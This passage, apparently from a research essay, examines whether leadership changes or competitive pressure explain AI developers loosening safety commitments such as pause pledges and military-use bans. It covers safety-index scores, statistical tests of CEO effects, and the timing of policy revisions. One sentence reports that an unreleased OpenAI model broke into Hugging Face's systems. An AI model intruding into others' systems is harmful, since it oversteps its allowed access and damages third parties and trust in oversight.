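Meta's grade has improved the most in information sharing since Winter 2025. The move from D- to D+ added 0.6 points in that domain and so about 0.1 to the overall score, nearly half of Meta's rise. This is the domain where companies get credit for answering the institute's survey, as Meta did in 2026. Answering probably helped elsewhere too, since sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which accounts for most of the indicators in the governance domain.

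Wang may have made the decision to answer the survey. If so, the higher score is partly a real leadership effect, but the effect is on Meta's openness and doesn't show that the company keeps more of its promises.

Meta's safety framework also became more detailed. The reviewers praised its threat modelling but criticised it for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving the board no power over deployment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European law. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice put pressure on more than one developer, so comparing Meta with the others removes some of the influence of these rules. Some would remain if the rules demanded the biggest changes from companies that had done least beforehand.

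Meta also kept its newer Muse models closed, after letting anyone download the weights of its Llama models. In Winter 2025 the institute had urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, because it considered the company's culture too relaxed about severe risks. One of the index's indicators covers protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and that protection is much easier to provide when the weights are secret. Keeping the models closed could therefore raise Meta's score whether the company did it for safety or to make money.

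Meta was under financial pressure. It expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Witman reports that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly warned Wang that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". If the incentive explanation is right, this much pressure should have made Meta's practices worse. Its score rose instead, which is mild evidence against a simple version of that explanation, though the pressure may also have discouraged Meta from giving away its models.

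Changes in the index itself worked against Meta. The Summer 2026 edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to the domain on current harms, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Two reviewers also left the panel after the winter edition, and one joined. Subtracting the average change across companies corrects for a harsher panel only if the panel became harsher towards every company by the same amount.

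The reviewers provide the most direct evidence for a leadership effect. They noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after its "leadership reshuffle", and gave the company credit for starting to engage with those risks. But they knew about the reshuffle when they graded Meta, and the new laws would explain the timing of the shift just as well. Meta's grade for existential safety was an F both before and after the reshuffle.

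A breach record would look less favourable, because it would count the weakening of Meta's pause pledge.

The next edition may look different again. In June 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence for the summer score, Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety and security start-up. By October Meta was letting them go, and a spokesperson blamed clashing work styles, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). The company said it remained focused on safety. The episode is a reason not to treat Wang's leadership as a single, settled policy.

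### xAI under the same chief executive

xAI is the reverse of Meta. Elon Musk ran the company throughout, yet its score fell from 1.17 in Winter 2025 to 0.65 in Summer 2026. Only DeepSeek fell further. Since Summer 2025, xAI is the only company of the seven to have fallen at all.

The fall of 0.52 happened at a company that kept its chief executive, so a change of chief executive cannot explain it. The fall also gives some idea of how much scores move for other reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all kept their chief executives since the first edition. Together, their scores have changed twelve times from one edition to the next, and five of those changes were at least as large as Meta's 0.22. Some of the movement comes from changes in the index's questions, but those changes affect Meta's score too.

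Two domains account for about 0.33 of xAI's 0.52 fall. Governance went from a D to an F, and information sharing went from a C to a D. The survey matters most in these domains, so the contrast between xAI and Meta is partly due to xAI no longer answering the survey questions and Meta starting to answer them.

xAI's circumstances changed in other ways too. Its merger with SpaceX came between the two editions. This undermines the basic logic of a before-and-after comparison, which cancels out the company's stable features only if it is still the same company. The merger could have lowered the governance grade directly, because one of the indicators in that domain is corporate structure. It can't be a general explanation for falls of this size, though, since DeepSeek's score dropped by slightly more without a merger.

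None of this clears Musk of responsibility, because the merger was largely Musk's choice. Before-and-after comparisons detect only differences between leaders, so they would miss a chief executive who had always been careless or who gradually lost interest in safety.

Several of xAI's co-founders also left in 2025 and early 2026. They ranked below the chief executive, as Wang does at Meta. A study that counts Wang's arrival as a change of leader should also count their departures, so it could not use xAI as an example of a developer whose leaders stayed the same.

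## Testing whether differences between leaders exceed chance

Two leaders of the same developer will usually have different records, even if neither has any influence on the number of breaches. Suppose a die roll determines the number of breaches each year, and leader A serves for two years and leader B for the next two. Their yearly averages will match only 11 percent of the time, and the gap between them will average about 1.4 breaches per year. If each served for eight years, the gap would still average about 0.7. Before explaining why a developer's record changed with its leader, researchers need to know how big a change chance alone would produce.

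The best tests come from research on company profits, national economies and sports teams, where there are hundreds of leaders to compare.

### How luck and trends can look like leadership

Trends, like luck, can make leaders seem to differ when they don't. If breaches are rising at a developer for reasons unrelated to its leaders, each new leader will look worse than the last. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, illustrate the problem with employment growth in large US cities. They shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served, so that many mayors were matched with years when someone else was in office. The mayors still seemed to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment growth, the same share as when they were in their actual order.

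Short terms make it harder to distinguish leaders' effects from chance. According to Carrier Management (2015), the management researcher Markus Fitza worried that chief executives' terms, which last only about four years, might be too short for a lucky event early on to even out.

American football shows how long it can take to tell skill from luck. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season of any coach in the National Football League. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches make no difference, and in 62 percent of them at least one coach had a first season that good. Using only each coach's first four seasons, they could not show that any coach in the league's history was better than average. AI developers have had safety commitments for an even shorter time, less than three and a half years.

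### The dispute over chief executives and profits

Researchers usually measure the influence of chief executives by splitting up the variation in company profits. They first measure how much of it the calendar year explains, then add the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. The "CEO effect" is the share added by the last step, most often near 15 percent.

Fitza challenged these estimates in 2014. He found a CEO effect of 17.7 percent in US companies' return on assets. He then replaced the returns with random numbers but kept the same chief executives in the same years. The measured CEO effect still averaged 13.3 percent, although the true effect was zero. Fitza concluded that the part of the effect clearly distinguishable from chance was only 3.9 to 5.0 percent.

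Quigley and Graffin (2016), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis with 3,627 chief executives and got similar results. They then tried adjusted r², which lowers the share of variation explained (r²) to allow for the number of variables in the model, and a multilevel model, which groups chief executives within companies and companies within industries.

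| Variation attributed to chief executives | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's 2014 estimate | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted r² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Both of their methods correctly find almost no effect in the random numbers and a substantial one in the real profits. Fitza's subtraction seems to remove too much, because the random numbers are pure noise, whereas noise makes up only about 54 percent of the variation in real profits, based on Quigley and Graffin's adjusted r² for the full model. Chance should therefore add about 6 points (0.54 × 11.0) to the CEO effect measured in real profits, not the full 11.

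But these random numbers represent only luck that starts afresh every year, and some luck lasts for much of a leader's term. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became chief executive of General Motors. They accept that their methods do not rule out this kind of luck, but they expect it to hide real differences between leaders as often as it creates false ones.

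That reply is weaker than it sounds, because these methods measure the spread between leaders, and luck usually widens it. Suppose half of all leaders add one breach a year and the other half prevent one. Suppose also that lasting luck adds or removes one breach a year for each leader, with equal probability. Half the leaders then appear to have no effect, and the other half appear to add or prevent two breaches a year. Luck has hidden as many real effects as it has exaggerated, but the variance, which here is the average squared effect, has risen from 1 to 2.

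Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* uses a model that allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's results to resemble the last. Under that model, neither the largest estimates of the CEO effect nor the claim that it is nearly all chance holds up.

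The CEO effect may also depend on whether a company is private or listed. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, compared 1,501 private Swedish companies with 178 listed ones and found a substantially larger CEO effect in the private companies. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was until November 2026, so studies of listed companies may understate how much these two developers' leaders matter. But the Swedish study also splits up variation in profits, so lasting luck could inflate its estimates.

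### Executives who move between companies

If leaders have their own habits, those habits should follow them when they change jobs. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked about 500 top executives who had worked at two or more large US companies between 1969 and 1999, for at least three years at each. The study did not estimate individual effects for executives who never moved, because their influence is hard to separate from the company's.

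Their model already accounted for the company, the year and the company's finances. Adding the executives raised adjusted r² by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. Executives also seemed to carry their habits from one company to the next. An executive associated with one percent extra debt at the first company was associated with about half a percent extra at the second.

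Bertrand and Schoar checked the timing by pretending that each executive had joined the second company three years early. The link between the two companies almost disappeared, so most of the changes came after the executive arrived. They still did not claim to have measured a causal effect, because companies don't hire executives at random.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to reproduce these results and mostly got weaker ones. They then scrambled the data by randomly assigning executives to companies where they had never worked. The executives could not have influenced these companies, so their apparent effects should have vanished, but the results were generally as strong as with the real data. Fee and colleagues had earlier found much the same when they scrambled chief executives who changed companies.

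This is a serious problem for the original study, but it doesn't prove that the executives had no influence. In *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, Carow (2024) simulated 10,000 datasets in which individuals did affect their companies. After scrambling, the individuals' effects were still statistically significant in 8,774 of them.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Carow simulated another 10,000 datasets in which companies differed but individuals had no influence. Individuals appeared to matter in 2,489 of them, mostly datasets in which few people changed companies. When hardly anyone moves, most people are observed at only one company, so the company's influence looks like the person's.

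As a second step, Carow recommends scrambling simulated results that contain known individual effects but have the same pattern of people and companies as the real data. This shows how much scrambling should reduce the share of variation that individuals explain if individuals matter. Carow tried this on 4,076 supervisory board members at 156 German companies. With individual effects built in, scrambling reduced the board members' share in 90 of 100 runs. With the companies' real return on equity, scrambling raised it every time. Return on assets and share returns also gave no clear sign of individual influence.

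Scrambling is least reliable when few people have served at more than one company, and only 11 percent of those board members had. Leaders move between AI developers even more rarely, so a scrambling test on them would probably show very little.

### Reshuffling whole terms of office

Berry and Fowler designed a permutation test that needs no executives who change companies. It needs only a list of who led each organisation in each year, and what happened that year. It has four steps:

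1. Fit a fixed effect for each leader, which amounts to predicting that leader's average result for every year of their term, and record r².
2. Reshuffle the order of the leaders within each organisation, keeping each leader's term whole and the same length.
3. Fit the leaders again in the new order and record the new r².
4. Repeat many times, and count how often a reshuffled order fits at least as well as the real one.

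A researcher would normally first subtract each year's average across organisations, for the same reason as in difference in differences.

In a minimal example, a hypothetical developer has two, three and seven breaches in three successive years. Leader A serves for the first two years and leader B for the third.

| Year | Breaches | Real order | Reshuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | B |
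| 2 | 3 | A | A |
| 3 | 7 | B | A |

The overall average is four breaches a year, so the total squared variation is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. In the real order, A has the years with two and three breaches and averages 2.5, while B has the year with seven. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/14, or 0.96. In the reshuffled order, A has the years with three and seven breaches and averages five, while B has the year with two. The squared errors then add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so r² is 1 − 8/14, or 0.43.

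The real order fits much better than the only other possible order. But if leaders made no difference, the real order would still fit better half the time, so the p-value is 0.5.

Both orders in this example have two leaders and the same term lengths, so they can fit random noise equally well. Keeping terms whole also accounts for trends. If breaches rise steadily, almost any unbroken run of years will look different from the next, and this will inflate apparent leader effects as much in the reshuffled terms as in the real ones. Scattering a leader's years at random would remove that protection. In simulations where leaders made no difference but each year's result partly resembled the last, a standard statistical test found leader effects far too often, while Berry and Fowler's test did not.

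### Politicians, chief executives and coaches

Berry and Fowler found that economic growth between 1876 and 2010 differed between national leaders by more than chance would readily explain. When they reshuffled the order of leaders 1,000 times, only three of the reshuffled orders fitted the growth data better than the real one. They estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. They found the effect in autocracies and in countries that had changed political system, but little sign of it in countries that were always democracies.

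US governors appeared to influence state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not overall income or employment. Mayors had no detectable influence on any of the six outcomes tested.

The results were clearest for sports coaches, who affected how often their teams won in all four major North American leagues and in college football and basketball. In professional football, coaches also accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the penalties that a team received. Penalties are perhaps the study's closest equivalent to a breach record, since they punish rule-breaking. However, nobody watches AI developers as closely as referees watch each play.

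Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect company outcomes. They studied nearly 600 large US companies from 1970 onwards and tested nine outcomes, including investment, debt, advertising and profits. Only cash holdings gave a p-value below 0.05. Even if chief executives had no influence, nine independent tests would have a 37 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one p-value that low.

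A small leadership effect could mean that chief executives have little influence over these outcomes, or that companies hire such similar people that replacing one with another changes little. In the second case, someone from outside the usual pool of candidates might run the company very differently.

The study does not rule out small leader effects. In simulations based on Berry and Fowler's datasets, the test often missed effects that accounted for 5 percent of the variation but almost always detected those that accounted for 25 percent. Like the studies of departures and illness, the study provides no direct evidence about safety commitments.

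### Applying the test to AI developers

If a developer has had the same leader throughout, reshuffling the order of leaders leaves its data unchanged, so it adds nothing to the test, however many breaches it has had. This rules out all six leading developers at chief executive level. Altman's five days out of office would not count as a change, because Berry and Fowler assign each year to whoever led for the largest part of it.

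A developer that changed leaders once has two possible orders of terms, provided that the two terms differ in length. With *m* such developers, there are 2ᵐ combinations of orders. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2ᵐ, which occurs when the real combination fits better than all the others.

| Developers with one change of leader and unequal terms | Combinations | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
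| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 |

The test therefore needs at least five developers to produce a p-value below 0.05, and with five, the real order must fit better than the alternative at every one. If it fits worse at even one, reversing the order there gives a better combination. At least two of the 32 combinations, counting the real one, then fit at least as well as the real one, so the p-value is at least 0.063. If leaders matter enough that the real order fits better 80 percent of the time at each developer, it will fit better at all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and the test will miss the effect about two times in three.

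Counting breaches more often, such as by month, gives a more detailed record, but a developer with one change of leader still has only two possible orders of leaders. More changes of leader at the same developer would help a lot. Three leaders whose terms all differ in length can serve in six orders, so two developers with three leaders each would have 36 combinations and a smallest possible p-value of 0.028.

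When two leaders serve equally long terms, swapping the order of their terms does not help test whether they differ, because the same years stay grouped together. Suppose a developer has two, three, seven and eight breaches in four successive years, with A in charge for the first two and B for the last two. A averages 2.5 breaches a year and B averages 7.5. If B goes first instead, the two averages switch, but the errors and r² (0.96) stay the same. The test therefore cannot distinguish the real order from the reshuffled one, even though average breaches tripled between the first term and the second.

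Meta has this problem. The AI Safety Index has published two editions with evidence from before Alexandr Wang took charge of AI there and two with evidence from after. Its scores for Meta therefore cover terms of equal length and cannot contribute to the test until a fifth edition makes them unequal.

A researcher who used a breach record instead of the index, and counted executives in charge of AI as leaders, could include Meta and Microsoft as long as the executives' terms were unequal in length. The smallest possible p-value would then be 0.25. It would fall to 0.125 if the researcher also counted Greg Brockman's running of OpenAI's daily operations as a change of leader. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so no pattern in these records could be statistically significant at that level.

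A larger sample of companies would help only if enough of them had changed leaders. Even then, the test assumes that results do not influence when leaders leave. In a supplement to their study, Berry and Fowler work through a case in which leaders make no difference but lose their jobs after a bad first term. In that case, the test detects leader effects too often if bad terms are less common than good ones, and too rarely if they are more common.

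This bias was small in their data, partly because company results barely predicted when chief executives left. It could be larger at AI developers. Meta changed its AI leadership after releasing disappointing models, not after breaking promises, but a rushed launch can lead to both weak models and broken promises.

The test can also allow for a delay before a new leader's decisions affect the record, as long as the researcher fixes its length in advance.

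### Mustafa Suleyman as a mover

Mustafa Suleyman is the closest to one of Bertrand and Schoar's movers among the current leaders. He co-founded DeepMind and was chief executive of another AI developer, Inflection AI, before joining Microsoft in March 2024. According to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), his new job covered Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other consumer AI products, and he reported directly to Satya Nadella. Inflection and Microsoft both made the White House commitments in July 2023, so a researcher could compare how they handled the same promises.

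In an invented example, Inflection has two breaches a year under Suleyman and four under the next chief executive, while Microsoft has five a year before Suleyman arrives and three afterwards. These numbers look like evidence of a leadership effect, because both companies have two fewer breaches a year with Suleyman in charge.

A model with a fixed effect for each company and each leader fits these four numbers exactly, but like the regression on three invented developers, it would fit any other numbers just as well. If Microsoft had gone from three breaches to five, the model's estimates would imply that Suleyman was better than his successor at Inflection and worse than his predecessor at Microsoft. No result could therefore count as evidence against Suleyman having the same effect on breaches at both companies.

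Bertrand and Schoar could check whether habits carried over from one company to the next because they had about 500 executives. In effect, they plotted each executive's record at the second company against their record at the first. A single executive provides only one point, which is consistent with a strong link, no link or a negative link.

Suleyman's two jobs were also quite different. At Inflection he was the chief executive of a start-up, but at Microsoft a more senior executive can overrule any decision he makes to delay a product. Inflection's White House commitments had been in force for only eight months when he left, so few can have fallen due. Microsoft also hired him as part of a change of strategy.

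Random assignment would remove this last problem. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) ran a large laboratory experiment, reported in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, in which they randomly assigned managers to several teams and controlled for team members' skills. Managers greatly affected their teams' success, and people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers picked at random. This is good evidence that the person in charge can matter in a small team, but an AI developer has thousands of staff, and its board will not choose a chief executive at random.

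The industry's other well-known moves are even less useful for studying breach records. Wang came to Meta from Scale AI, which mainly supplied training data and did not build leading models. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, but he was never OpenAI's chief executive and left before the safety commitments began. Ilya Sutskever went from OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence, which has no breach record to compare.

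## Dating policy revisions against leaders' statements and rivals' revisions

Leading AI developers revise their policies much more often than they change leaders. Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and February 2026, all under Dario Amodei. For each revision, researchers can check whether the leader had already changed their mind, whether a new pressure had already appeared, and whether other developers had already made the same change.

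### What each order of events suggests

| Order of events | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's view changes, then the policy changes, while the pressures stay the same | Leadership | Nothing else changed that could explain the revision |
| A new pressure appears, the developer revises its policy, and the leader then gives a new justification | Incentives | The justification came too late to be the cause |
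| Several developers with different leaders make the same revision | A shared cause | It would be a coincidence if all the leaders had changed their minds separately |

Suppose a chief executive tells staff in March that the company's pause pledge is pointless. The company drops the pledge in June, though no rival has launched anything and no investor has threatened to leave. The chief executive's change of mind is the best explanation. Suppose instead that a rival launches a much better model in April, the company drops the pledge in June, and the chief executive first calls it pointless in July. The rival's launch is the more likely cause.

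Rivals launch models so often that a launch shortly before a revision is weak evidence that it caused the revision. If rivals launch one major model a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one launch in the 30 days before any given date is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. With two a month, it is 86 percent. Even if launches that cause revisions always do so within 30 days, finding a launch in that window favours a causal link by only 1.6 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.63) at the one-a-month rate. Researchers should decide beforehand which events count as new pressure and how far back to look.

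### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how competition could weaken safety whoever is in charge. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

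A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, which is 100 units. With two equal firms, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50 percent to 51/101, a gain of about 0.5 percentage points. With ten, it raises the chance from 10 percent to 11/101, a gain of about 0.9 points. The extra unit adds the same danger to the world in both cases, but the smaller firm gains nearly twice as much from it.

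When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well keep racing and hope to win. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where the two Chicago researchers work, suggests that this helps explain why some leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. If so, a leader's sincere worry is a poor predictor of what the company will do.

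The model also complicates the idea that companies break promises because they are short of money. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make its arrival safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number.

A company that convincingly commits to moving slowly can cause its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. But a voluntary policy is hard to make that convincing. Anthropic, for example, promises only to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old version might get no advance notice.

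If the model is right, we can expect developers to weaken their safety commitments as serious rivals multiply, and to support rules for everyone while avoiding promises that bind only themselves. The model doesn't predict which developer will weaken its commitments first, or in which month, so leaders could still influence the order and timing.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments. Since competition could explain either a rushed launch or a delayed one, anyone who cites it as the cause needs to say in advance which to expect.

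### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

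Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

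In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- **Politics.** Governments have acted slowly on AI safety and now give priority to competitiveness and growth.
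- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as currently impossible, and probably dependent on help from national security agencies.

OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors ten months earlier. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism.

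Google DeepMind's first framework provided for pausing deployment or development. Its February 2025 revision made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider the earlier pause commitments effectively void. They also found that Meta had retreated on pausing, although Capacity reports that Meta called the framework it published with its Muse Spark model in April 2026 "strengthened".

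The table counts from each company's first framework. Meta's end date assumes that the reviewers' criticism refers to the April 2026 revision.

| Developer | First framework | Weakening | Months between | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 | Adoption may depend on what others adopt |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | May lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker |
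| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 | Promises to delay only if it leads or its rivals are safe |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | 14 | Strict application not required if rivals are laxer, according to a reviewer |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their commitments depend on competitors long before Anthropic's version 3.0. Only Meta's revision came later, by about six weeks. These dates rule out one popular account, in which Anthropic retreated first and the others followed.

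### How the clauses about competitors differ

The four revisions went in the same direction but were not equally drastic. OpenAI made the mildest change to a pause pledge. Its framework still required it to halt development of any model that reached the highest danger threshold, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The next table compares OpenAI's clause with Anthropic's, which applies to what Anthropic calls highly capable models.

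| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals have strong safeguards | Keeps its full safeguards | Matches or exceeds its rivals, and delays until it can |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May lower its own, within limits | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| The company is clearly ahead | Keeps its full safeguards | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
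| The company can't tell what its rivals are doing | Keeps its full safeguards | Uses its best judgement |

The last row probably matters most, because developers keep much of their safety work secret. Without firm evidence, OpenAI can't relax its safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay. Amodei has expressed far more worry about catastrophe than most of his rivals, yet his company has the looser rule here. Anthropic keeps some promises that don't depend on competitors, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

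Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the appendix on competitors was still there.

### Judging the retreat by its dates

None of the four revisions clearly fits the leadership pattern. Version 3.0 still covers existential threats, and Anthropic's explanation gives no sign that its leaders had become less worried. They did change their minds on a narrower point, but this followed a change in circumstances. Anthropic had hoped that governments would cooperate on the most difficult safeguards by the time its models needed them, and it concluded that this wasn't happening.

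The incentive pattern fits better. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* what two people at Anthropic have since said about the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

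The sequence of events is less clear than those remarks suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The company was preparing for pressure it expected, so looking for a rival's launch just before February 2026 would not help explain the revision.

A better clue may be how close each promise was to restricting the developer. In 2023 no model was near the thresholds, so a promise to pause had little immediate effect. By 2026 Anthropic's models had clearly approached some of those thresholds. A smaller revision in May 2025 fits the same pattern. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its next security standard had to stop, in the same month that it first applied that standard. OpenAI revised its framework when it thought it was close to having systems that could create severe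 risks.

This timing supports the incentive explanation, because the same leaders made promises when they were easy to keep and loosened them as they became harder to keep. But a company also learns what a rule requires only when it has to apply it. Anthropic gave a technical reason for its May 2025 change, saying that the misuse it was guarding against didn't depend mainly on insiders stealing a model. Researchers would need internal documents to know whether engineers reached that conclusion before anyone noticed that the original standard would be hard to meet.

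Predictions are more persuasive than explanations made afterwards. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They based this on the industry's economics, not on any leader's character. Anthropic changed its policy 19 months later.

The strongest evidence is that four developers with different leaders retreated within 14 months. This makes a shared cause likely, but competition is only one candidate. The political climate in the United States changed over the same period, and every developer faced the same difficulty in measuring dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers it oversimplified but not wrong to blame competitive pressure for Anthropic's decision, as one press account did. That judgment seems about right for all four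 developers.

### Support for a pause, on conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI conditionally endorsed a pause within days of each other, a few months after version 3.0. Like Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both companies want a pause only if their rivals, including those in China, also stop on identical terms that outsiders can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

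These endorsements of a collective pause give us almost no evidence about how leaders differ. They could be new justifications for the retreat, since it is easy to support a pause that may never happen, but a leader who always wanted a collective pause and never believed in pausing alone would say the same thing. The race model predicts these statements from either kind of leader, because rules that bind every company relieve each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

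OpenAI soon provided a more informative case by slowing down on its own. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) of the models it planned to deploy next. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

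OpenAI paused although no rival had agreed to stop, and it describes the tighter security as a burden on its research. The pause contradicts the strongest version of the incentive explanation, in which no leading developer ever slows down alone, but it is only weak evidence for leadership. The break-in and the test results came before the pause, just as commercial pressure would come before a decision it caused, though here the pressure was towards caution. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which gave rivals little time to get ahead.

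It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its pledge to halt development at the Critical threshold. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls, which may or may not count as the safeguards that the framework required the company to specify. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

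### Zuckerberg on open models

Mark Zuckerberg's position on open models, whose weights anyone can download, shows how much a timeline's starting date matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg publishes an essay arguing that open models are safer and better for Meta |
| April 2025 | Llama 4, an open model, gets a lukewarm reception |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it chooses to open, because of safety risks |
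| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark as a closed model and says it plans to open the underlying technology |
| September 2026 | Meta launches a new family of open models |

In July 2025 Zuckerberg expressed a new worry about safety, and nine months later Meta released a closed model, which fits the leadership pattern. Starting the timeline in April 2025 puts a commercial disappointment before the worry, which fits the incentive pattern. Between those months, Meta also put Alexandr Wang in charge of AI, so the change of view may not have been only Zuckerberg's.

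Meta had a clear commercial motive for the closed release. *Life After Llama* interprets the release, with paid access for developers to follow, as positioning Meta to compete for business customers. Zuckerberg had argued in a 2024 essay that Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them, but that argument no longer applied once Meta wanted to sell access.

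*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Meta returned to open models, which makes a lasting change of view about safety less likely. But Meta may have developed better safeguards in the meantime, or judged that these particular models were safe enough. Either way, a study that codes Zuckerberg as "in favour of open models" throughout would miscode at least April to September 2026.

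Closing a model doesn't break or weaken a safety commitment, and many safety researchers would welcome it, so this timeline adds nothing to Meta's breach record. It is still a warning that a leader's stated view can change as easily as the pressures on the company.

### Policies on military use

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. The first steps are publicly documented.

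| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed exceptions for some government agencies |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |

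Google is the most useful of these cases because Sundar Pichai was chief executive both when the company made its pledge and when it dropped it. Google adopted the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract. By 2025 the pressure came from elsewhere, and Hassabis and another executive justified the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, in which they argued democracies should lead. Hassabis had also changed his position. When he and DeepMind's other founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they had insisted on a ban on military use.

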